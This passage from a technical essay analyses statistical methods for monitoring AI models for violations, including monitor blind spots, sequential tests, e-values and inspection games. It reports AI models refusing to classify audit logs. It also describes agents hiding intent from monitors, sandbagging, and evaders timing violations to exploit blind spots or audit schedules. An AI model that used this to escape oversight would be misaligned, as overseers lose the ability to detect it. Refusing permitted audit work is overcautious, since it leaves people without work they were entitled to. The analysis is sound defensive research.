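$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study pairs of models that judged the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another way of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for two monitors that each miss 20% of violations cuts the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing one of them with a monitor that misses 15%, at the original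 correlation, would help about as much.

Those figures are for single attempts, and using different monitors can help much more when an evader repeats itself. Consider a system that runs two checks and flags an episode if either check does, where the first check is the monitor with the 10% blind spot. On one attempt, running the same monitor again raises the average hit rate from 45% to 67.5%, and adding an equally accurate monitor with an unrelated blind spot raises it to 69.8%. Over 20 attempts of one kind, the evader's chance of escaping detection every time is still 10% if the same monitor runs twice, but only about 1% with two different monitors. If half of the second monitor's blind spot overlapped with the first one's, the chance would be 5%.

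### Learning, patching and replacement

Developers usually patch a monitor after it catches something, because they don't know about most of its misses. Suppose patches raise the example monitor's hit rate from 50% to 90% on the kinds of violation it can catch. Its average hit rate rises from 45% to 81%, but the blind spot remains, so an evader that repeats one kind of violation still has a 10% chance of lasting 20 attempts. The blind spot's share of misses rises from 18% to 53%.

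A monitor's hit rate can also fall without either side learning anything. Among evaders that have each escaped five times using the same kind of violation, 78% have happened on the original monitor's blind spot. That monitor's chance of catching the next attempt is therefore 11%, down from 45% at the start. The rate will fall faster if evaders also learn to repeat what worked or choose when to act.

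Training against a monitor can also teach a model to evade it. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which agents under strong training pressure from a monitor kept cheating but hid their intent from it. The hit rate fell, but the base rate did not fall with it. The number of flags on real violations depends on the base rate multiplied by the hit rate, so a drop in flags could mean that the model has improved or that the monitor has got worse. To tell which, the operator needs audits that don't depend on the same monitor.

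A gradual change in the odds does not always change who wins a long series. If a favourite's chance of winning a round falls steadily from 55% to 49% over 1,000 rounds, its average chance is 52%, and it still wins the series about 90% of the time. But it is the underdog in the last sixth of the rounds, so its overall lead is a poor predictor of who will win the next round.

When developers replace the model, the old record may not apply at all. At a base rate of 1.9%, a company running 1,000 episodes a day would need more than four months to measure a 52% win rate, and the model or the monitor may well change in that time.

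### Ratings that follow a changing player

The constant *K* sets the size of Elo's updates. A larger *K* makes ratings follow changes in skill faster but also makes them noisier. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) gives the approximate time constant as 4*s*/*K* games, where *s* is about 174 on the usual Elo scale. After one time constant, the rating has on average closed 63% of the distance to the player's true level, and after three it has closed 95%. Once the rating has settled, its random error has variance *sK*/2.

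| *K* | Games to close 95% of a gap | Typical random error in points | Lag if skill rises 1 point every 10 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,085 | 9 | 70 |
| 5 | 417 | 21 | 14 |
| 20 | 104 | 42 | 3 |
| 60 | 35 | 72 | 1 |

At this rate of improvement, the best *K* is about 5. Lag and noise then produce a combined error of about 25 points, which is larger than the 14-point gap between a 52% favourite and its opponent. More data does not reduce this error while the drift continues.

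Rating lag can also make the weaker side look stronger. Suppose an evader improves by one rating point per attempt and *K* is 20. Its rating then trails its true skill by about 35 points. A monitor with a steady, accurate rating could appear to be 14 points ahead, with a 52% chance of winning a round, when it is really 21 points behind, with a 47% chance.

Players who compete rarely may never have an up-to-date rating. Szczecinski found that the ratings of most national football teams had not settled after six years of matches. Noise also makes differences between ratings look larger than they are. In Szczecinski's simulation with *K* at 60, dividing the differences by about 1.4 gave the best predictions. A measured difference of 100 points then means a 60% chance of winning instead of 64%.

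*Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) provides some theoretical support for using Elo when skill changes. It extended earlier proofs, which assumed fixed skills, by giving a condition under which Elo ratings follow changing skills. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) found that Elo ratings adapted significantly faster when they included information about individual moves. For a monitor, the equivalent might be to use each episode's suspicion score instead of only whether the score was above the alarm threshold.

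Elo ratings have no measure of their own uncertainty. Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, set out a simple method for rating large groups of players whose abilities change. Glickman's Glicko system gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, *RD*, which is the standard error of the rating. A player rated 1,500 with a deviation of 50 probably has a true strength between 1,402 and 1,598. Results move a rating further when its deviation is large, and they also shrink the deviation. As time passes without games, the deviation grows again. After *t* rating periods it is

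$$RD'=\sqrt{RD^2+c^2t},$$

up to a maximum of 350, the value for a new player. The constant *c* reflects how quickly skill changes. If a deviation of 50 should take 100 idle periods to return to 350, *c* is about 35. After ten idle periods the deviation is 120, and the 95% range has widened from 98 points either way to 236.

A patch can change a monitor's skill overnight. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) describes a later version of the system that allows for sudden improvements. When results are inconsistent with a player's rating, the rating moves further than usual and its uncertainty increases. An operator usually knows when a patch went in, so they could widen the deviation that day without waiting for surprising results. After a complete replacement, the deviation would go back to 350. The 95% range for the new monitor's chance of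 winning a round against an opponent with the same rating would then run from about 2% to 98%.

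## Pooling weak evidence across many episodes

A good monitor can produce mostly false flags because innocent episodes far outnumber violations. Suppose a company runs 100,000 episodes and 2% of them contain a violation. A monitor with a 98% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 1,960 of the 2,000 violations and 4,900 of the 98,000 innocent episodes, so only 29% of its 6,860 flags are correct.

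A single flag is therefore weak evidence that the model broke the rules in that episode, but the total number of flags is strong evidence of whether it breaks them at all. A model that never broke the rules would receive about 5,000 flags in 100,000 episodes, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 140. A model that receives 6,860 flags is almost certainly breaking the rules in some episodes, though the flags alone can't show which ones.

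### How well AI models audit transcripts

Those rates are close to what current models achieve. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson tested whether AI auditors would be good enough for a future in which agents work throughout the economy. They reused METR's transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of these transcripts for reward hacking and for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The collection has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. For sandbagging, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and then had another model delete mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning.

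Hall and Thompson used two auditors from METR's original study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to classify the logs. A different prompt might have avoided these refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept close to METR's wording to make the results comparable.

| Behaviour | METR's best monitors (2025) | Hall and Thompson's best auditors (2026) |
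|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 87% caught | Nearly all caught |
| Sandbagging | 78% caught | About 80% caught |

Both columns assume a false-alarm rate of 5%. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports a GPT-5 hit rate of 98% for reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, so a better model can't explain the rise from 87% to 98%. The two studies may have used different transcripts, since METR released only about two thirds of its collection. With at most 103 examples, a measured 98% is also consistent with a true hit rate as low as 93%.

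The sandbagging result is harder to apply to real use because METR's prompted examples are often obvious. METR expects that real sandbagging could look like the work of a weaker model, and that detecting it might require comparing a model's performance across many tasks.

OpenTools reports a burden on reviewers of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 2% base rate and a 98% hit rate, that implies a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

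In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce found a severe case of overstated success in 1.8% of the public coding sessions it studied. At that rate, the monitor from the opening example would raise nearly three false flags for every true one. In 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rate was 0.1%, so the monitor would raise about 50 false flags for every true one.

### Estimating how common violations are

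An operator can estimate the base rate without knowing which flags are true. The share of episodes that the monitor flags, φ, is *bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*, where *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Solving for *b* gives

$$b=\frac{\varphi-f}{h-f}.$$

In the opening example, the monitor flags 6.86% of episodes, so the estimate is 1.86/93, or 2%. With 100,000 episodes, the sampling error would rarely exceed 0.2 percentage points.

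An error in the assumed false-alarm rate matters far more. If the operator assumes 5% and the true rate is 6%, the estimated base rate comes out at 3% instead of 2%. METR's collection contains 1,014 innocent transcripts that people reviewed by hand, which is enough to estimate a 5% false-alarm rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points, so the operator could barely tell a 2% base rate from zero, however many episodes the monitor reads.

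Reviewers can remove most of this uncertainty by reading a random sample of the flags. If they read 500 of the 6,860 flags and judge each one correctly, they will find that about 29% are true, and the estimated base rate will usually fall between 1.7% and 2.3%. Comparing this month's flags with last month's is also safer than relying on absolute figures, because the false-alarm rate cancels out if the monitor and the type of work stay the same.

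### From one episode to one model

To judge a model, the operator compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model breaks the rules in a share *b* of its episodes, and under the second it never does. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is under the first hypothesis than under the second. For an episode with suspicion score *s*, it is

$$\Lambda(s)=(1-b)+b\,\frac{p_{\text{violation}}(s)}{p_{\text{innocent}}(s)},$$

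where the fraction compares how often violations and innocent episodes get that score. In the opening example, a flag is 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, times as common among violations. But a model with a 2% base rate is innocent in 98% of its episodes, so one flag multiplies the odds that the model breaks rules by only 0.98 + 0.02 × 19.6, or 1.37. A pass multiplies them by 0.98.

If episodes are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. (Correlated episodes count for less, as fewer independent ones would.) With natural logarithms, each flag adds 0.316 to the running total and each pass subtracts 0.020, so a flag outweighs about 16 passes. A violating model draws flags in 6.86% of its episodes, and the average change per episode is

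$$0.0686\times0.316-0.9314\times0.020\approx0.0033.$$

That is too little to notice in one episode, but over 10,000 episodes it adds up to about 33, or odds of more than 100 trillion to one.

The operator still has to combine this evidence with how likely a violation seemed beforehand. If only one model in a hundred breaks the rules, evidence of 19 to 1 raises the probability that a particular model is breaking them from 1% to just 16%. Raising it to 99% requires evidence of about 10,000 to 1, which takes roughly 2,800 episodes on average to collect.

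### What sets the speed

The average gain per episode, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, sets a limit that no test can beat. Suppose an operator fixes the chance of missing a violating model at, say, 5%, and then looks for the test that least often condemns an innocent one. By a result called the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the best possible chance of condemning an innocent model after *n* episodes shrinks roughly as

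$$e^{-nD},$$

where *D* is the average gain. With *D* at 0.0033, every 700 episodes or so make a false verdict ten times less likely. Doubling *D* would halve the number of episodes.

The gain depends on the base rate and the monitor's threshold. The table shows the average number of episodes needed to reach evidence of 1,000 to 1 for the monitor from the opening example and for a stricter one with the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage check.

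| Share of episodes with a violation | 98% hit rate, 5% false alarms | 83% hit rate, 0.4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 37 |
| 2% | 2,100 | 400 |
| 0.5% | 31,000 | 4,200 |
| 0.1% | 760,000 | 86,000 |

The stricter monitor is better in every row, although it misses more than eight times as many violations. A few missed violations hardly matter when judging the model, and a low false-alarm rate makes every flag more informative. A loose threshold can still be justified for blocking individual violations if a miss would do serious harm. An operator who keeps the full scores can block at the loose threshold and also judge the model on the likelihood ratio of every score.

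The first column also shows how the method fails when violations are rare. At low base rates, *D* is roughly proportional to *b*², so halving the base rate quadruples the number of episodes required. A model that breaks the rules once in a thousand episodes raises the looser monitor's flag rate from 5% to 5.09%. Few operators know the false-alarm rate that precisely. An ordinary change in the type of work could easily shift it by more than 0.09 percentage points, and more episodes would then only make the operator more confident in a wrong answer.

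### Wald's sequential test

These figures are averages, and an operator doesn't know beforehand how many episodes a particular model will need. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) with the sequential probability ratio test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough to choose between two hypotheses.

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a monitor catches 52% of violations or 48%, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. The operator starts with a total of zero and checks known violations one at a time. Each catch adds ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.080, and each miss subtracts the same amount. The operator stops and concludes that the rate is 52% if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and that it is 48% if the total reaches −2.94.

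The limits follow from the error rates. Any sequence of results that ends at the upper limit is at least 19 times as probable if the rate is 52% as if it is 48%, so the total chance of ending there is also at least 19 times as high. That chance is about 95% at the higher rate, so it is at most about 5% at the lower one.

In this example every step has the same size, so the test stops when the numbers of catches and misses differ by 37. This is the gambler's ruin contest with 37 units on each side. The average length of the test is the average final total divided by the average step. If the true rate is 52%, the total ends at 2.94 in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in the rest, for an average of 2.65. The total rises by an average of 0.04 × 0.080, or 0.0032, per episode, so the test takes about 830 episodes on average. A test with a fixed sample and the same error rates needs about 1,690.

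The saving isn't guaranteed, since about 9% of these tests run past 1,690 episodes. If the true rate is 50%, halfway between the hypotheses, the average rises to about 1,370 because the total doesn't drift on average towards either limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, but their proof covers only cases in which one of the two hypotheses is exactly true.

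For the model that breaks the rules in 2% of episodes, the test takes a little over 800 episodes with the looser monitor. By then, the model has committed about 16 violations. Pooled evidence can therefore limit harm that builds up slowly, but it comes too late to prevent harm that a single violation can cause.

The test's accuracy and speed also depend on the violation rate it assumes. If the operator tests for a 2% rate and the model actually breaks the rules in less than about 0.95% of episodes, passes outweigh flags on average. The total then drifts down, and the test will usually clear the model even though it breaks the rules. The same test would need about 19 episodes to catch a model that breaks the rules in half its episodes, while a test designed for that rate would need three or four.

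This use of weak evidence has a precedent in medicine. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered patients over many years. A single death in a doctor's practice rarely looks suspicious, but the encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test* cites work by Spiegelhalter and colleagues showing that Wald's test could have helped identify Shipman well before the police did.

### Testing changes to a chess engine

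Chess programmers use sequential tests on a very large scale. Stockfish, a free chess engine, improves mainly through small code changes. A system called Fishtest uses volunteers' computers to play each proposed version against the current one, and applies a generalised form of Wald's test to the results. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the usual hypotheses for a Stockfish change in fast games are a gain of 0 Elo points and a gain of 2. Developers of weaker engines, which are easier to improve, use 0 and 10.

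A change from February 2026, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026), passed its first test after 89,472 games. The new version won 23,291, lost 22,895 and drew the rest, a lead of about 1.5 Elo points, or roughly a ninth of the gap between a 52% player and an even one. It then had to pass a second test with slower games, which took another 95,880. The limits on the running total were ±2.94, as in the example above.

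| Date of change | Wins | Losses | Games, including draws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,924 | 3,653 | 14,992 | Passed as a gain |
| 28 February 2026 | 23,291 | 22,895 | 89,472 | Passed as a gain |
| 8 February 2026 | 133,271 | 133,575 | 517,472 | Passed as harmless |
| June 2026 | 224,168 | 225,282 | 890,520 | Failed as a possible loss |

The December change, also listed by Next Chess Move, was worth about 6 points and needed only a sixth as many games as the one on 28 February. The two longest tests were run to check whether a change did any real harm. In the first, which Next Chess Move lists under 8 February, a programmer had simplified a formula, and the simpler version passed despite losing slightly more games than it won. In the second, listed under June, the change lost by about 0.4 points, close to the midpoint between the two hypotheses, where a sequential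 test is slowest. An operator who wants to replace a monitor with a cheaper one also needs to check for real harm, and could avoid much of the testing by accepting a slightly larger loss.

Tests designed to detect small differences play more games than they need when the difference is large. In a forum thread, a tester described running an engine against a version of itself that searched one move less deeply. By the time the test stopped, the stronger side had 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, and its lead was over seven times the usual margin of error. Linscott, in *sprt and margin of error*, replied that the settings suited small improvements and that a tester expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points would probably choose different ones.

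A pass also applies only to the conditions of the test. In Next Chess Move's records, one set of changes passed two tests, of 21,424 and 33,410 very slow games, but a third test confirmed that the changes made the engine weaker in fast games. Similarly, a model that passes on short programming tasks may behave differently on long ones.

Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest saves substantial computing by analysing games in pairs. Many openings favour one side, and when each version plays both sides of an opening, most of that advantage cancels out. In the fast test from 28 February, the variance was about half what it would have been with independent games, so pairing roughly halved the number of games needed. A monitor's operator could similarly give a suspect model and a trusted one the same tasks, so that differences in how suspicious the tasks look would largely cancel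 out.

The small gains accumulate. The Stockfish team reported that version 18 was up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17, about the sum of thirty 1.5-point gains.

### Looking at the results too often

Wald's test allows a check after every episode because its limits account for repeated checks. An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the analyst looks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Looking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance to about 14%, and ten looks raise it to 19%. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain, because a random walk eventually strays more than two standard deviations from its starting point.

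In the same forum thread, Laskos calculated what would happen if chess programmers stopped a test as soon as one version seemed 95% likely to be better. Within 3,000 games, they would wrongly accept 68% of changes that made no difference. Raising the requirement to 99.9% or more kept errors down, but only over a chosen range of test lengths.

A monitor's operator will probably check a dashboard every day and has no natural stopping date. The operator therefore needs an anytime-valid test, whose error rate holds no matter how often anyone checks. Most such tests use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistics, describes an e-value as a gambler's winnings from betting against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true.

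Here, the gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the model breaks rules. Using the likelihood ratios from before, each flag multiplies the money by 1.372 and each pass multiplies it by 0.980. If the model is innocent, the average multiplier is

$$0.05\times1.372+0.95\times0.980=1,$$

so the gambler gains nothing on average. Suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching 20 dollars. Since the average must stay at one dollar, that can happen at most one time in 20. In general, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses it to limit false alarms over an unlimited period when checking whether a model's predicted probabilities are still accurate.

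If a model breaks the rules in 2% of episodes, the gambler reaches 20 dollars after a little over 900 episodes on average. The main difference from Wald's test is that this test has no lower limit, so it never produces a finding that a model is innocent.

The guarantee holds even with a wrong guess about the violating model's base rate, which only slows the gambler's winnings or turns them into losses. But the false-alarm rate must be no higher than the operator assumed. An operator who knows only that this rate is at most 6.4% can base the bets on 6.4% and keep the guarantee. If the true rate is 5%, however, even the best bets would need about 17,000 episodes. Measuring the false-alarm rate on more innocent transcripts would probably be the easiest way to improve such a test.

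### Uses on AI systems

Several groups applied e-values to AI systems in 2025 and 2026. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025) pools evidence within one task instead of across tasks. A second model scores an agent's progress after each step. The method converts the scores so far into a likelihood ratio between failing and successful runs, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. It can use any scoring model, because it learns from past runs how often failures and successes produce each pattern of scores. That would suit monitors like METR's, which rarely gave scores between 0 and 10.

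*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that learning from a finite sample of past runs weakens the exact guarantee to one that holds with high probability over that sample. The same caution applies to pooling across episodes, where the false-alarm rate is also estimated from a sample.

An auditor may also want to choose the next test based on earlier results, for example by returning to the kinds of task the model has already failed. This invalidates most ordinary statistical tests. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), which is about choosing a trained model's settings, calls this problem the central obstacle to testing in stages. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) avoids it by using e-values, which remain valid under any rule for choosing what to examine next.

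Watermark detection may be the closest match to pooling very weak evidence. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's text, and a single word provides almost no evidence about whether the pattern is there. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) multiplies e-values as the text grows and stops when the product reaches 1/α.

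### Detecting a change

The discussion so far assumes that the model either breaks rules from the start or never does. A model can also start breaking them after an update, and a running total is slow to reflect the change. Over 10,000 episodes without violations, the total from the opening example falls to about −30. If the model then starts breaking the rules in 2% of episodes, the total rises by only 0.0033 per episode and needs about 9,000 episodes to return to zero.

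A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, fixes this by never letting the total fall below zero. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. If ℓ is the logarithm of the latest episode's likelihood ratio, the new total is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ell_t),$$

and the operator raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen limit. This is equivalent to running a separate test from every possible starting date and watching whichever has the most evidence.

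With a limit of 7, the chart would detect the change after about 1,900 episodes on average, compared with more than 11,000 for the plain total with the same limit. Because the chart checks so many starting dates at once, it will eventually raise a false alarm about any innocent model, in this case after roughly 400,000 episodes. A company running 1,000 episodes a day would therefore detect the change in about two days and have a false alarm about every 13 months. Lowering the limit to 5 would cut the delay by about a third, but false alarms would come every seven or eight weeks.

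If the operator knows when an update happened, an e-value test that starts on that date is simpler than CUSUM, and it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a fixed level. CUSUM is more useful for unannounced changes, such as a shift in the kind of work users bring.

A change in the monitor, rather than the model, can also cause an alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem for AI judges with a method that combines many cheap automated judgments with a smaller number of trusted labels. A simpler check is to have the monitor score the same old transcripts every week. If its scores shift, the monitor has changed.

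## Opponents that choose when to break the rules

So far, we have assumed that the chance of a violation does not depend on how often anyone checks. But an evader that can guess the audit rate may break the rules only when checks are rare, and an auditor who expects few violations may stop checking to save money. Each side's best choice depends on what the other is likely to do. Game theorists call this an inspection game and have used it to study arms control, tax audits and fare dodging.

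The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a pair of language models. A solver does a task and may break the rules, and an auditor decides whether to check the result.

### A one-round game

Suppose the evader gains 1 from a violation and loses 10 if an audit catches it. The auditor loses 1 for each audit and gains 50 for each catch. For now, audits are always accurate. The table gives the auditor's payoff first and the evader's second.

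| | Evader complies | Evader violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | −1, 0 | 49, −9 |
| Auditor does not check | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

No fixed pair of choices lasts. If the auditor always checks, the evader complies and the audits waste money. If the auditor then stops, the evader starts violating again. In the game's only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random.

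The auditor has to check just often enough that a violation gains the evader nothing on average. If *g* is the gain from a violation and *S* is the loss from a catch, the audit rate times *S* must equal *g*. The evader has to violate just often enough that audits break even. If *k* is the cost of an audit and *R* is the reward for a catch, the violation rate times *R* must equal *k*. So

$$\text{audit rate}=\frac{g}{S},\qquad \text{violation rate}=\frac{k}{R}.$$

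With the numbers above, the auditor checks 10% of episodes and the evader breaks the rules in 2%. In 1,000 episodes, the auditor checks 100 and the evader breaks the rules in 20, and the auditor catches two of those violations on average.

If the operator doubles the evader's loss to 20, the audit rate halves to 5%, saving 50 audits per 1,000 episodes, but the violation rate stays at 2%. A lower violation rate wouldn't last, because audits would then lose more than they gained on average, and the auditor would cut back until violations benefited the evader again. George Tsebelis made this argument in a 1990 article, *Penalty has no impact on crime*, which Agarwal and colleagues cite.

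To reduce violations, the operator has to change the auditor's payoffs. Doubling the reward for a catch or halving the cost of an audit halves the violation rate to 1%. The model also allows a penalty for auditing an innocent episode. A penalty of 1 would nearly double the violation rate, to 3.9%, because auditing would be worthwhile only if violations were more common.

Real audits make mistakes. If the evader is also punished after a false alarm, breaking the rules raises its chance of punishment in an audit by only the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. With the 87% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate of METR's best monitors, the audit rate has to rise from 10% to about 12%. With a 60% hit rate, it has to rise to 18%.

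False alarms can also distort the auditor's incentives. An auditor who earned 50 for every adverse verdict, right or wrong, would average 2.5 per audit from a 5% false-alarm rate alone, more than the audit's cost of 1. Agarwal and colleagues show that the auditor then audits every episode and, if the penalty is large enough, the solver always complies. The operator would be paying for an audit of every episode and wrongly punishing the solver in one of every 20 innocent episodes.

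### An auditor that stopped checking

Agarwal and colleagues tested these incentives on programming problems, using two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One copy, the solver, either wrote a program or declined the problem. The other, the auditor, then either wrote one test to expose a fault in the program or stayed silent. Submitting a wrong program counted as a violation, so the experiment involved no deliberate evasion. Training alternated between the two models for 80 rounds.

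In one run, the rewards stayed fixed at values that looked reasonable. The auditor earned 1 for exposing a real fault, lost 1 for failing a correct program and lost 2 for writing an invalid test. Partway through training, it was staying silent 99.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the solver improving until checking was no longer worthwhile. This is probably only part of the reason, because about 60% of the solver's answers to new problems were still wrong at the end of training. The auditor received no penalty for staying silent about a faulty program, while an auditor that wrote an invalid test one time in three would have averaged a reward of zero at best.

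In another run, a controller switched among eight sets of rewards according to the results. Wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%, while they stayed near 60% under both sets of fixed rewards that the researchers tried. The default rewards from the failed run were among the eight, and the controller ended up ranking them third, with almost the same estimated value as the best set. The failed run may therefore have suffered more from keeping its rewards fixed than from the particular rewards it used.

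Much of the improvement came from declining problems. When the researchers forced the solver to answer the problems it had declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all problems, so it had mostly declined problems it would have failed. On a separate set of programming problems, the solver gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with simple fixed rewards, but it solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run, so luck may account for some of the differences.

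Agarwal and colleagues also propose a safeguard against auditors that flag nothing. A more reliable judge would review every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the judge finds a fault that the auditor passed, both the auditor and the solver lose reward. The auditor could then no longer hide errors by staying silent, but if the random share is small, the penalty would still have to be large to deter the solver.

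### Rationing inspections over many periods

An auditor often has a fixed number of checks, too few to cover every period. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied this problem in 1962 for arms control agreements. In his model, an inspector has *m* inspections to use over *n* periods. The other side sees each inspection as it happens and wants to violate the agreement once without getting caught. The inspector scores +1 for a catch, −1 for an undetected violation and 0 if no violation occurs.

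An inspector has one inspection to use over two periods. If the inspector uses it in the first period and the evader waits, the evader can safely violate in the second, which gives the inspector a score of −1. If the inspector saves it and the evader waits, an inspection in the second period is certain, so the evader never violates. The inspector's scores for the first period are therefore as follows.

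| | Evader waits | Evader violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | +1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

Let *p* be the chance of inspecting in the first period. The inspector's average score is −*p* if the evader waits and *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, if the evader violates in the first period. The best *p* makes these scores equal, since otherwise the evader would choose whichever option was worse for the inspector. That gives *p* = 1/3 and an average score of −1/3. The evader also violates in the first period a third of the time. The evader gets away with a violation in four games out of nine, the inspector catches one in nine, and the evader never violates in the other four.

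Larger games reduce to smaller ones in the same way, one period at a time. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the general solution, which for Dresher's game is

$$V(n,m)=-\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}},$$

where the symbol $\binom{n}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose *m* periods out of *n*. For two periods and one inspection, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 2, which gives −1/3 again. With one inspection for ten periods, the inspector should use it in each of the first nine periods with probability 1/11, and save it for the last with probability 2/11.

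| Periods | 10% coverage | 30% coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.82 | −0.48 | −0.20 |
| 100 | −0.80 | −0.41 | −0.07 |
| 1,000 | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| No limit | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0 |

Adding periods at the same coverage barely helps an inspector with a thin budget. To see why, write *c* for the coverage, *m*/*n*. When *n* is large and *c* is below one half, each term of the sum in the denominator is about *c*/(1 − *c*) times the next larger one. The sum is therefore close to $\binom{n}{m}$ times (1 − *c*)/(1 − 2*c*). The numerator is exactly (1 − *c*) times $\binom{n}{m}$, so the score tends to

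$$-(1-2c).$$

An inspector who picked periods at random would do equally well against an evader that violates once. The inspector would catch the violation with probability *c* and miss it with probability 1 − *c*, for the same average score of *c* − (1 − *c*). In a long game, clever timing therefore adds almost nothing to random sampling. Coverage of one half is enough to make violations unprofitable, but only because the evader loses exactly as much when it is caught as it gains when it succeeds.

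A larger penalty does make up for a small inspection budget. If the evader loses *b* times as much when caught as it gains from a success, von Stengel's formula puts the break-even coverage in a long game at 1/(1 + *b*), so 10% coverage is enough when the penalty is nine times the gain. The one-round paradox disappears because the inspector has already paid for the inspections and saves nothing by leaving them unused.

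An inspector with few inspections does much worse when the evader can violate repeatedly. With one inspection over ten periods, the inspector's average score is −0.8 if the evader can violate only once, but −4.1 if it can violate in as many periods as it likes until a catch ends the game. Von Stengel proved that the best inspection schedule is the same in both cases, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. This helps because an inspector rarely knows how many violations have gone undetected.

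### Committing to an audit rule

In the one-round game, the auditor checks only as long as checking is worthwhile. With commitment, the operator instead announces a random audit rule before the evader acts and keeps to it even when the audits find nothing.

If an operator commits to auditing slightly more than 10% of episodes, the evader loses on average from any violation, so a rational evader complies. The operator still runs about 100 audits per 1,000 episodes, but the 20 violations disappear. Harsher penalties also become useful again, because doubling the penalty halves the audit rate needed to deter every violation.

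Commitment helps the inspector less when the stock of inspections is fixed and visible. In Dresher's original game it doesn't improve the inspector's score, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. Michael Maschler changed the scoring in 1966 so that a caught violation hurts both sides, which is more realistic for an inspector who would rather have had no violation. Suppose the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from an undetected one. With one inspection for two periods, the inspector's average loss is then 2/3 without commitment and 1/3 with it. In both cases, the inspector has a one-third chance of inspecting in the first period.

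In von Stengel's extension of Maschler's result to many violations, the evader complies while any inspections remain, then violates in every period after the last one. An operator can prevent this by selecting each episode for inspection independently at a fixed rate, so that the evader never sees the inspections run out. If several agents face the same audit rule, the operator also has to consider how they might respond together. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, judge a rule by the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor.

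The random draw must be trustworthy. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a sampling system that lets outsiders recompute which items an audit should have selected. Its break-even penalty is the same as above, at 9 times the gain for 10% coverage and 19 times for 5%. But if the party under audit could secretly repeat the draw until it got a favourable one, those penalties would be far too small. With five hidden attempts at 10% coverage, the audit would catch the bad item only if all five draws selected it, so the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

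A commitment to audit is also hard to keep when it works, because the audits find nothing and cutting them looks like an obvious way to save money. Writing the audit rate into software would probably help, as would an audit budget that the operator can't spend on anything else.

### When a catch costs the future

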